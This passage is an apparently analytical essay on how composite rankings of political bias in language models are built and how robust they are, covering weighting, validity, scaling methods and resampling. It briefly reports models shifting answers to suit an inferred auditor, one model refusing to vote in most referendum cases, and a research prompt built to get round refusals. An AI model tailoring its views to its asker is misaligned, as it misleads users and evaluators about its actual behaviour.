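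In this case, the composite would be better without the noisy fourth experiment. A difference of one true standard deviation is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the composite's noise with all four experiments, and 3.6 times with only the three reliable ones. It would be best to keep the fourth experiment but give it about a seventh of the weight of each of the others.

The orientation tests are an obvious candidate for the noisiest experiment because the base models answer them incoherently. The wording of a test also matters for conversational models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes 300 variations of the Political Compass Test given to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. The language, instructions and answer format all significantly affected the models' positions on the compass.

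This is compatible with Rozado's earlier finding that conversational models score consistently when he repeats a test, because his repetitions kept the same basic design. If a particular answer format shifts some models' scores more than others, that difference affects the ranking, and repeating the test won't remove it. Rozado did randomly vary the neutral phrases around each question, which should average out some of the effect of the wording.

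One could give more weight to the more reliable experiments, but the OECD handbook warns that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure. Orientation tests would probably get a high weight if reliability were judged by repeated runs, even though Rozado considers them the experiment least like ordinary use of a chatbot.

### When equal weights are reasonable

The best-known defence of equal weights comes from research on prediction. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, replacing the fitted weights in a regression with equal ones loses almost no accuracy. He also showed that equal weights are more robust. Dawes made a similar case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* for using simple weights to predict numerical outcomes such as graduate students' grades.

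With political bias, unlike grades, there is no agreed outcome to predict. This rules out the test Wainer and Dawes had in mind, but it also leaves nothing to fit better weights to. LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT have known leans, but two models are far too few to estimate four weights.

Weights based on the correlations between experiments would also be unreliable. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, assuming roughly normal scores, so the weights would partly reflect chance. Since researchers have no agreed theory of which kind of political bias matters most, equal weights are at least easy to understand, and readers can see that nobody adjusted them to favour a particular company.

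Changing the weights may also affect the ranking less than the differences in influence suggest. In the example with experiments A to D, the equally weighted composite correlates at 0.95 with the one that gives D 45% of the weight. If the scores are roughly normal, about one pair of models in ten would change order, or around 19 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. Most of these pairs would be close together in the ranking, so equal weights would be enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to order models with neighbouring ranks.

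The defence works best when the experiments are about equally reliable, make independent errors and correlate with each other to a similar degree. If all the correlations are equal, the row sums are too, so equal weights give equal influence. In *Step 6*, a set of training slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) advise against averaging when the correlations are not strong enough, and give 0.4 to 0.8 as a suitable range. The correlation of 0.2 in the example is below this range, although a low correlation could come from noise as well as from experiments measuring different qualities.

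The errors in Rozado's experiments aren't independent, because three of the experiments share texts. He could have averaged those three first and given the result half the weight, but the orientation tests would then have received the other half. Given his doubts about such tests, a plain average seems the better compromise. Generating separate texts for each experiment and using a different labeller for sentiment would reduce the shared errors without changing the weights.

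## Whether the experiments measure the same thing

The mean of a model's four z-scores may estimate a single political lean behind all four results, or it may only summarise four results with different causes. The calculation is the same either way, but interpreting the mean as an estimate of one lean requires evidence that the experiments measure the same thing.

### The argument for averaging

The argument for the first reading runs as follows:

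1. Every model has a position on a single left–right scale.
2. Each experiment reflects this position, with some error of its own.
3. The errors of different experiments are largely independent.
4. The average is therefore more accurate than any single experiment.

Rozado gives a short version of this argument when he writes that combining the four methods draws on each method's strengths and reduces that method's limitations.

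As in the earlier formula for noise, each z-score combines a true position with an error:

zᵢₖ = λₖtᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here tᵢ is model i's true position, λₖ (between 0 and 1) is how strongly experiment k reflects that position, and eᵢₖ is the error. If the errors are independent, experiments j and k correlate at λⱼλₖ. If every λ is also 0.8, any two experiments correlate at 0.64. A single experiment correlates with the true positions at 0.80, and the average of four correlates with them at 0.94.

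If the first premise is false, this gain disappears. Four experiments that measure unrelated qualities don't correlate with each other, and their average correlates at only 0.5 with each quality.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measurements of a supposedly single quality agree. The premises predict clear positive correlations between the experiments. They also make a more specific prediction, because each of these three products equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄:

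r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

Suppose vocabulary and policy correlate at 0.8, sentiment and the orientation tests also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.2. The four experiments can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04. Such unequal products would suggest that the experiments measure two separate qualities, or that particular pairs of experiments share errors.

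This check can't detect the shared errors that seem most likely in Rozado's study, where three experiments use the same texts. If those three correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with the orientation tests, all three products are 0.16. A single political lean that the tests measure badly would produce this pattern, but so would a writing style that affects the three text experiments alike. Good correlations alone therefore can't establish the third premise, which depends on how the experiments were designed.

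### What each reading allows one to conclude

If all four experiments measure the same political lean, a model's composite score should predict its result in a fifth experiment. A researcher could then swap one good experiment for another without changing what the composite means, and could treat disagreements between experiments as measurement error. The researcher could also fairly say that one model is further left than another.

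If the ranking summarizes distinct qualities, it supports only the narrower claim that one model's results were further left on average across these four experiments, weighted equally. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, education and life expectancy, and it can be useful without these being the same thing. Low correlations between the parts of such an index are not a flaw, but replacing one part changes what the index measures.

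If the first reading is right, another set of equally good experiments should give nearly the same order, apart from swaps between models with close scores, but there is no reason to expect this if the second is right. Rozado's caveat about other mixtures of methods does not settle which reading is right.

### Agreement on direction and agreement on order

In each of Rozado's experiments, conversational models leaned left. This is good evidence for a general leftward lean, at least on American topics, but it does little to support the ranking, which depends only on the differences between models.

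The argument for averaging depends on models that are further left than their peers in one experiment also being further left in the others. The invented models P, Q and R don't meet this condition. All three lean left on both vocabulary and sentiment, but their order on one is the reverse of their order on the other.

Rozado doesn't report the six correlations between his four experiments, which would be the obvious evidence on whether they measure the same thing. Anyone calculating them should use only the 20 conversational models, because including LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT would inflate the correlations. For example, suppose two experiments are uncorrelated across the 20 models, and the scores in each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding one model that scores −4 in both experiments and another that scores +4 in both raises the sum of the products of the scores from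 0 to 32, and the sum of squares in each experiment from 20 to 52. The correlation becomes 32/52, or 0.62.

An experiment that can tell the two tuned models apart may still rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the wrong order, because those two presumably differ much less.

### Base models and very small models

The six base models score near the centre on the orientation tests but lean mildly left in the other three experiments. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers to the test questions may explain the difference.

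This explanation is plausible because random answers on a political test usually produce a centrist score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) gives direct evidence from the Political Compass Test. The researchers measured the share of answers that pointed towards the economic left rather than away from it, which would be 50% for random answers. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, scored exactly 50%, and the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 71%. In the Qwen 3 family, the share rose from 55% for the smallest model to 67% for the largest.

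A model that answers at random and a model with moderate views can therefore get the same score, even though their answers differ. When the researchers told the largest Gemma to act as a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic questions, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left. The smallest Gemma chose extreme answers most of the time, in no consistent direction.

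Incoherence would affect the vocabulary experiment differently, because a base model's rambling text still contains ordinary English phrases, which may lean Democratic on Rozado's word list. The discrepancy could therefore arise even if base models have the same political leaning in tests and essays.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* avoided incoherent replies by reading the probability that a base model gave to each permitted answer, but the results still conflicted between questionnaires. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored −0.49 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, slightly left of centre, but +2.33 on the economic axis of SapplyValues, right of centre. The instruction-tuned version was left of centre on both, at −4.24 and −1.67.

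One possible reason is that both Llama 3 base models may have agreed with nearly everything. They scored below −4 on the social axis and close to zero on the economic axis. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always picks "strongly disagree" gets 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. If the scoring is roughly symmetrical, always agreeing would give about 0 and −4.4, which is very close to what the base models scored.

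Some of the small conversational Gemma and Llama models that do well in Rozado's ranking may look moderate because they respond weakly to political content, as the smallest Gemma 3 does.

If small models look more centrist in all four experiments, the results will correlate partly because of model size. A high correlation would then seem to be evidence that the experiments measure a single political quality, even though some of the correlation came from ability. Comparing models of similar size, or removing the effect of size before calculating the correlations, would help separate political differences from differences in ability.

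### Agreement between questionnaires

The best evidence for convergent validity comes from economic questions. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* gave 26 models three questionnaires (the Political Compass, 8Values and SapplyValues) and correlated every axis with every other. The Political Compass's economic axis correlated at 0.92 with that of 8Values and at 0.91 with that of SapplyValues. A model that looked economically left-wing on one questionnaire nearly always did on the others.

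The social axes agreed less well. The Political Compass describes its social axis as running from libertarian to authoritarian, but the models' scores on it correlated at only 0.03 with their scores for authority on SapplyValues, and at 0.72 with their scores for cultural progressivism. Two axes with similar names therefore measured different things, at least in language models.

The economic and social scores within the Political Compass had a correlation of 0.00. Among American politicians, economic and social views tend to go together, which is why a single left–right scale describes them fairly well. This result suggests that the same scale may describe language models badly.

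The fourth experiment in Rozado's composite uses three tests, each with an economic and a social axis. If the two axes have equal spread and don't correlate, their average correlates at only 0.71 with each. A model's place on the combined scale would then depend heavily on the decision to weight the axes equally. In the other experiments, the mix of economic and social topics on which the models wrote has a similar effect, though it is less visible.

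The strong agreement on economics is only limited evidence that the three questionnaires measure the same thing, because they all ask models to choose from fixed answers. Anything about this format that affects a model's answers affects all three. The models' questionnaire scores were also not linked to their errors in labelling news articles, so agreement between questionnaires may not extend to other tasks.

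Another error the experiments may share is that models adjust their answers to whoever appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on the Political Compass and two sets of Pew Research Center survey questions, 1,627 questions in all. With the usual prompt, all six models leaned left on all three tests. When the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted substantially.

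If models answer by default as though a progressive researcher were testing them, their answers will lean left on every questionnaire for the same reason, so three matching results will not be independent confirmation. If some models also adapt to their audience more than others, those that adapt most could rank furthest left on all three questionnaires, and averaging would not correct the error.

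### A questionnaire and real referendums

Barmettler tested directly whether two political measurements agree. For the first, he gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Its questions are about policy proposals, such as a national minimum wage, and have four possible answers from yes to no. He used 67 of the 75 questions, leaving out those about dividing a budget.

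The second measurement used 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, read official information about each proposal and voted yes or no. Barmettler repeated this in Switzerland's four national languages and with three amounts of information. His main results come from the short summaries in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98% of those cases, which left eight models.

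He then calculated how often each model agreed with each of six parties and used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rank orders, to compare these agreement rates with the parties' order from left to right. A value of −1 means agreement falls with each step from the leftmost party to the rightmost, and +1 means it rises with each step.

On the questionnaire, ρ averaged −0.77 across the eight models, so they agreed most with the left. On the referendums, it averaged +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the Centre party. The change was statistically significant (p = 0.008). All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives the lowest p-value this test can produce with eight models.

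That is strong evidence against treating a questionnaire's left lean as a fixed property of the models, but not against combining the two measurements in a signed ranking. A shift that all the models share does not affect such a ranking.

Barmettler also made a comparison more directly relevant to rankings, between each model's left–right position on the questionnaire and its tendency to vote with the Social Democrats rather than the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), so a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which party it tended to vote with.

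This result is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to +0.6, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. Even if it were 0.5, a study of eight models would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Barmettler's finding therefore doesn't establish whether the measurements agree.

The 66 models were also very similar on the questionnaire, varying less along its main axis than the politicians did within four of the six parties. When real differences are small, noise makes up more of the variation and lowers the correlation between measurements. If the true correlation between two measurements is 0.8, but real differences account for only 50% of the variance in one and 70% in the other, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.47.

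Some of the disagreement may come from some models' reluctance to approve change. Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler classified a yes vote as progressive in 23 referendums and conservative in 17. A model that voted no on everything would take the conservative side in 23 of these 40 and look slightly right-wing. Using equal numbers of both kinds of referendum would remove this error, but adding more referendums with the same imbalance would not.

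Barmettler prefers the explanation that models support progressive ideas in the abstract but become more cautious when a specific law has drawbacks. This is plausible, but the two measurements also differ in other ways. The questionnaire allowed four answers and included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries allowed two answers and included no arguments. He points out that the models' votes were 81–96% consistent when he gave them more information, so the missing arguments are unlikely to explain much of the change.

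### Conflicting rankings from 2025 and 2026

Published rankings often seem to contradict each other. The table compares the 2025 composite with three later results. The second results column shows the share of paired political requests that Anthropic counted as even-handed in November 2025. The third shows the share of answers that made only a left-leaning argument in the *Washington Post*'s June 2026 test, as The Decoder reported it.

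The last column comes from *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the Swedish study that Chalmers University of Technology publicised in October 2026. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked six models for essays, speeches, letters and other texts on 107 political proposals. The column gives the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or ambivalent when the prompt didn't ask for a particular side.

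| Developer | Rank among 20 in the 2025 composite | Even-handed pairs, November 2025 | Left-only answers, June 2026 | Mostly neutral issues out of 107, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 17 | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% | GPT Chat Latest: 77 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 43 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 31 |
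| xAI | Grok Beta: 2 | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 40% | Grok 4.3: 9 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | V4 Pro: 70% | V4 Pro: 11 |

OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test but was by far the most neutral in the Swedish study. Google's model ranked near the bottom of the composite but at the top of the next two rankings. Grok ranked second in the composite but was neutral least often in the Swedish study.

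This may not all be due to the methods. Most of the rows compare different versions of a model, and developers can change a model's political behaviour between versions. The Swedish study also used another language and another country's issues. Only the *Post*'s figures show the direction of a model's bias. A low count of neutral texts means that a model often took a side, but doesn't show which one.

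The results conflict less for the two models that appear in both the *Post*'s test and the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek gave more left-only answers than Grok in the *Post*'s test. A rough left–right score for the Swedish study is a model's average distance from the socialist Left Party minus its average distance from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues' figures give −0.03 for DeepSeek and +0.35 for Grok, so DeepSeek is again further left. One pair of models is hardly a test of convergent validity. A proper comparison would need more models, with the same versions in both experiments.

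GPT's score on this scale is +0.10, the second furthest right of the six, whereas it was furthest left in the *Post*'s test. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT, and GPT's neutral texts keep it from being very close to any party. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that no model is significantly closer to one party than to another after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The Swedish results give some evidence that one scale is not enough, because a single left–right score would show part of Grok's difference from the other models but not the issues that produced it. Across the 107 proposals, the positions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with those of the other models, while Grok's average was 0.63. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender, where it took more conservative positions. For example, the other five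 models' texts leaned towards introducing a third legal gender, while Grok's leaned against it.

Mistral Large 2512 appears in both the Swiss and Swedish studies. It voted no in 83% of the Swiss referendums. On every Swedish proposal, however, fewer than half of its texts opposed the idea, and on 31 of the 107, most of its texts gave only supporting arguments. The proposals differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the task probably explains part of the contrast, because a request for an essay about a proposal encourages arguments for it more than a ballot does.

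Anthropic's study allows a cleaner comparison because it scored the same models in more than one way. Besides even-handedness, it measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on even-handedness but below all four on this measure, while Llama 4 rose from last place to fourth. The rankings differ because the two measures assess different things, not because the models were updated. Anthropic cautions that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

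*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the *Post*'s method. It argues that forcing a model to agree or disagree with short statements brings out latent tendencies that the model may compensate for in a realistic conversation. If so, a short-answer test and a test of longer answers measure different things, and their average would describe neither kind of answer well, even if both tests were accurate.

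### Why stable answers are not enough

These doubts matter less if models keep their relative positions when their exact scores change. Barmettler argues that they do on questionnaires, citing *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on the same questions with ten different introductions. Differences between models accounted for 90–98% of the variance in scores, depending on the axis, and the wording of the introduction accounted for less than 2%.

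This is good evidence that a questionnaire gives repeatable results, but repeating one experiment can't show that it agrees with another. To see why, add a term to the earlier formula:

zᵢₖ = λₖtᵢ + sᵢₖ + eᵢₖ

The new term, sᵢₖ, is anything about model i that consistently affects its result in experiment k but is unrelated to the shared left–right position. Grok's habit of voting no is an example. Rewording the prompt changes only the last term, eᵢₖ, so a score that is stable across rewordings can come from tᵢ, sᵢₖ or both.

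Two experiments can each give stable results without agreeing with each other. Suppose differences between models explain 95% of the variance in each experiment. The experiments will correlate at 0.95, the upper limit set by their stability, if all of those differences reflect the same quality, and at 0 if they reflect unrelated qualities.

On the Political Compass, for example, differences between models explained 97% of the variance on the economic axis and 95% on the social axis, so both were very stable. Yet scores on the two axes did not correlate.

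Asking the same questions with ten different introductions is also a fairly mild test of stability. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. In the same paper, turning on reasoning mode in Qwen 3 models moved their economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average. On the social axis, one of the four models moved in the opposite direction from the other three, so a change in procedure can alter the gaps between models as well as their average.

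GPT-5.4 was the most consistent model in Barmettler's referendum experiment, giving the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the proposals. But like the other seven models, it was less left-leaning in the referendums than in the questionnaire.

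## Other scales, and tests of how firm a rank is

Z-scores put experiments with different units on one scale by dividing by the standard deviation. Other scales divide by something else or ignore the sizes of the differences, and they can rank the same models differently. The table applies five scales to the four invented models, first without and then with the left-wing model L. A higher score means less left-leaning, except for average ranks, where 1 is the least left-leaning.

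| Scale | Without L | With L |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scores | P 0.56, R 0.55, Q 0.32, S −1.43 | Q 0.81, R 0.74, P 0.48, S −0.39 |
| Min-max, observed range | P and R 0.75, Q 0.67, S 0 | Q 0.92, R 0.89, P 0.79, S 0.46 |
| Min-max, possible range | Q 0.461, R 0.458, P 0.448, S 0.421 | No change |
| Average rank | P, Q and R 2, S 4 | No change |
| Z-scores with frozen means and standard deviations | P 0.56, R 0.55, Q 0.32, S −1.43 | No change |

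### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling gives the lowest score in an experiment a 0 and the highest a 1, and places the others in proportion:

(x − min)/(max − min)

On vocabulary, P has the highest score (−0.01), so it gets 1, and S has the lowest (−0.04), so it gets 0. R is two-thirds of the way from S to P, so it gets 0.67. On sentiment, R gets 0.83 and P gets 0.50. P and R therefore both average 0.75.

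Like z-scores, min-max scores keep the relative sizes of the gaps within an experiment, so the order depends on the ratio between the two divisors, which are now the ranges. Without L, the ranges are 0.03 and 0.30, and their ratio of 0.1 is exactly the threshold at which P and R swap places. Including L widens the ranges to 0.13 and 0.35, which raises the ratio to 0.37 and changes the order to Q, R, P.

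A new model changes the existing models' min-max scores only if it sets a new minimum or maximum, whereas even a model inside the existing range would change every z-score a little. But just two models set the whole min-max scale for each experiment, and they may be at the extremes partly by chance.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) uses min-max scaling to compare five measures of political bias in AI-written news summaries. The researchers took the minimum and maximum of each measure over all the models and inputs they tested. They also reversed the three measures on which a low value is better, so that 1 always meant the best result.

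One could scale each measurement using its lowest and highest possible scores instead of the observed ones. These limits are fixed at −1 and +1 for vocabulary and −2 and +2 for sentiment, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But the four models cover only 1.5% of the possible range on vocabulary and 7.5% on sentiment. Sentiment therefore has five times as much influence as vocabulary, and the combined ranking is the same as the ranking on sentiment alone.

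### Average ranks

Another method is to rank the models in each experiment and average the ranks. P is first on vocabulary and third on sentiment, Q is third on vocabulary and first on sentiment, and R is second on both, so all three average 2.

Average ranks use only the order of the models within each experiment, so outliers affect them less. L comes last in both experiments, and making its scores more extreme would not change any model's rank. But large differences can also disappear. P's sentiment score could fall from −0.40 to −0.54 without changing its rank, because S would still be further left at −0.55.

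New models can still reverse an old comparison if they fall between two models in some experiments but not in others. Suppose a newcomer scores −0.015 on vocabulary, between P and R, and −0.20 on sentiment, further right than every other model. It pushes R down one place on vocabulary, and both P and R down one place on sentiment. P's average rank is then 2.5 and R's is 3. If the newcomer instead scores −0.005 on vocabulary and −0.35 on sentiment, R's average rank is 2.5 and P's is 3. If the first newcomer is already in the ranking, adding two models like the second puts R ahead of P.

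### Frozen means and standard deviations

Scoring later models with the means and standard deviations of the first group of models preserves the sizes of the differences between models and keeps new models from changing old comparisons.

The first group still permanently fixes how much a vocabulary difference counts relative to a sentiment difference. If L had been in that group, Q would lead P in every later edition. The scale also becomes less informative if later models differ in ways the first group did not. For example, if the first models all had almost the same sentiment score, a modest difference in sentiment between two later models would produce a very large gap between their z-scores.

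A method from essay grading shows how to check how much the first group matters. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tests small language models as essay graders. One of its scoring methods stretches the grades so that the worst and best essays on a topic get the lowest and highest marks. This cancels out a grader's general harshness or leniency, but makes each essay's mark depend on the other essays. In a frozen version, the researchers set the scale from 30 essays per topic and applied it to the rest. They repeated this with 200 random choices of the 30 essays and averaged the results.

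One could do the same for political bias by computing each measurement's mean and standard deviation from ten randomly chosen models out of 20, ranking all 20 on that scale, and repeating this 200 times with a new random ten each time. If two models nearly always keep their order, that order depends little on which ten were chosen.

### Fixed reference scores

Some AI developers fix the scale with reference scores instead of a population. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared versions of Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, across many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a lower reference score f, from a model that Beam should at least match, and an upper one h, from a stronger model that serves as the target. A raw score s becomes

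(s − f)/(h − f)

A score equal to the lower reference becomes 0 and one equal to the upper reference becomes 1. Scores outside this range aren't clipped, so a model better than the upper reference gets more than 1. The company averages these scores within categories such as safety and instruction-following, then averages the categories. It labels the rescaled score z in its report, but this isn't a z-score, because the rescaling uses no mean or standard deviation.

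Adding new models doesn't change old comparisons unless someone changes the references. Reflection AI raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, so its report warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same reference set.

In the four-model example, if S is the lower reference and P the upper one, R and Q tie at 1.17 and P gets 1. If Q replaces P as the upper reference, P gets 1.75, R 1.42 and Q 1, so P goes from third to first even though the raw scores are the same. This happens because S and Q are only 0.01 apart on vocabulary, and dividing by such a small gap gives vocabulary a lot of influence.

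For political bias, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT would be natural references. A model at 0.3 would be three-tenths of the way from one to the other, which is easier to understand than a number of standard deviations. But the scale would depend on how strongly Rozado tuned the pair, and any experiment in which the two scored close together would dominate the composite.

With one type of average, the choice of reference makes no difference to the order. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper about models that predict when events will happen, divides each model's score on a dataset by that of a reference model. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, which means multiplying them together and taking the root. When two models are compared, the reference cancels:

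(score of A/score of B) = [(a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × … × (a_D/b_D)]^(1/D)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two models' raw scores on the first of D datasets. The comparison depends only on A's and B's own results, so neither a new reference nor a new model can change their order. The method needs positive scores with a meaningful zero, which rules out Rozado's signed scores. It would suit OpenAI's bias score, as long as no model scored 0.

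### Item response theory

All of these methods start from one score per experiment. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing and scoring tests, works with the individual answers instead. It jointly estimates each test-taker's position and each question's properties.

In a common version for questions with two possible outcomes, the probability of one outcome is

Pr = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

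Here θ is the test-taker's position, β is the position at which the two outcomes are equally likely, and α is how sharply the question separates test-takers on either side of β. Suppose β is 1. If α is 2, the probability is 12% for a test-taker at 0 and 88% for one at 2. If α is 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the test-taker's position. The method therefore gives more weight to questions with a high α, whereas a simple average weights all questions equally.

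Wachter, Radloff and colleagues applied this method to political bias in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025). They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and had eight experts and peers review them. They tested six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama 3.2 model, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of each. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words, and a Mistral model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

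The researchers first modelled whether a reply avoided taking a position, using the formula above. (Their printed version has a minus sign in the denominator where the standard one has a plus.) They then estimated each model's left–right position from the remaining replies. This second stage used an extended formula with a separate threshold for each step between answers, because the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be the same size as the step from "disagree" to "agree".

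ChatGPT avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies and the ordinary Llama model in 55.02%, while the four tuned models did so in 0.42% to 12.56%. When the ordinary Llama did answer, it fell between its left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

Treating avoidance separately is better than asking again until the model picks an option, as Rozado did in 2024. The conclusion about bias is less well supported, because the study did not test whether a model that won't say if it agrees with a statement still writes left-leaning policy recommendations. The two ordinary models were also old or very small.

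The study also has a statistical problem, because its 630 replies to each statement came from only six models. Repeated replies from one model are not like replies from different people, so the question weights mainly reflect what separated these particular left-wing and right-wing versions. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are relative to the tuned models and that the automatic sorting of replies needs checking.

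Adding a model doesn't change the order of the older ones if the maintainer keeps α and β fixed and estimates only the new model's θ. If the maintainer estimates everything again, the question weights change and older models can swap places. In either case, the method assumes that a single position explains a model's answers. That would be hard to defend for a questionnaire like the Political Compass, on which models' economic and social scores don't correlate.

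### Three other composites of political bias

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, combined the direction and consistency of a model's answers. They asked 43 models survey questions on four divisive topics, including abortion and immigration, ten times each, and classified each answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. The directional score is

D = (Democratic answers − Republican answers)/all answers

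A positive score means that the model favours the Democrats, so the sign is the reverse of Rozado's. The researchers then calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the three categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) Entropy is 0 if all the answers are in one category and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, if they are spread evenly across the three. The final score is D × (1 − H/log₂ 3), which moves the scores of inconsistent models towards zero.

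For example, a model with four Democratic answers and six neutral ones has a D of 0.4 and a final score of 0.15. Another model with six Democratic, two Republican and two neutral answers also has a D of 0.4, but its final score is 0.05.

The penalty does not always work as intended, because entropy does not account for which categories are opposites. A model that gives nine Democratic answers and one Republican answer has a D of 0.8 and a final score of 0.56. A model that gives eight Democratic and two neutral answers has the same D but a final score of 0.44. The second model gets the larger penalty even though none of its answers oppose each other. Peng and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean either neutrality or inconsistency.

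The scores of the 41 models with enough valid answers ran from −0.39 for Gemma 2 27b to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM 2.5 20b, with a mean of 0.23. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranks 19th of 20 in Rozado's table, scored 0.80. The models gave usable answers only 66% of the time on average, and closed models only 45%, even with a second prompt designed to get round refusals. Some scores may therefore rest on few answers.

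Chen's composite from October 2025 has a different purpose, because it measures the amount of bias without its direction. It adds four terms:

B = 0.45 × P/√2 + 0.25 × (1 − T) + 0.25 × |S| + 0.05 × (1 − ω)

P is the distance from the centre of a political compass, T is how closely the answer keeps to the question, S is how positive or negative its tone is, and ω is how objective it is. Four language models, each trained for one of these measurements, scored 1,800 answers by six models.

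This score can't order models from left to right, because both P and |S| ignore the sign. It also counts things that are not political bias in the usual sense. A politically neutral answer could score 0.25 for its gloomy tone alone, or nearly that much for straying from the question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, about 0.36, and the other five models were between 0.21 and 0.26. Chen divides P by 2 in the text but by √2 in the formula. Using 2 would cut partisanship's largest possible contribution from 0.45 to 0.32.

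*PoliticsBench* produces a signed composite score. A grader scores each political trait in a model's response from 0 to 20, and the researchers convert the score to a scale from −10 to +10. They then multiply the scores for left-wing traits by positive weights and those for right-wing traits by negative weights.

These three composites use fixed ranges, so adding models can't change the existing scores. But as with min-max scaling with possible ranges, a measure has little influence if the models' scores cover only a small part of its range.

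### Rank intervals from resampling

Readers who have the underlying answers can test a published ranking themselves. A basic test is to estimate how much the ranks would change if the researcher had happened to use different prompts or get different answers.

Bootstrapping simulates this by drawing a new sample from the data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explain how to apply it to a combined score. For each task, they draw as many test items as the task originally had, then calculate the combined score and the ranks from the new sample. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the results gives an interval for each model's score and rank.

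For Rozado's ranking, the procedure would be:

1. Draw topics, public figures and test questions with replacement, using the same draw for every model.
2. For each item drawn, draw from the model's answers to it, again with replacement.
3. Recalculate the raw scores, means, standard deviations, z-scores, composites and ranks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

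The vocabulary, policy and sentiment experiments share texts, so all three need the same draw of texts. Otherwise the test would treat their shared errors as independent, and the ranks would look firmer than they are.

Drawing both items and answers matters because they are separate sources of variation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* splits the variance of a model's score on the Political Compass into the average variance between repeated answers to the same prompt and the variance between the average scores for different prompts. Repeating one prompt reduces only the error that comes from the first. Suppose the variance is 0.16 between runs and 0.04 between prompts. With ten prompts and ten runs of each, the standard error of the average is √(0.04/10 + 0.16/100), or 0.07. With 100 runs of a single prompt, it is √(0.04 + 0.16/100), or 0.20.

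A similar problem arises when several texts are about the same topic. Rozado's 810 policy texts per model cover only 27 topics. If a model's average label varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.06, three times what it would be if the texts were independent. All the models wrote on the same topics, so they share much of this error, and it affects their order less.

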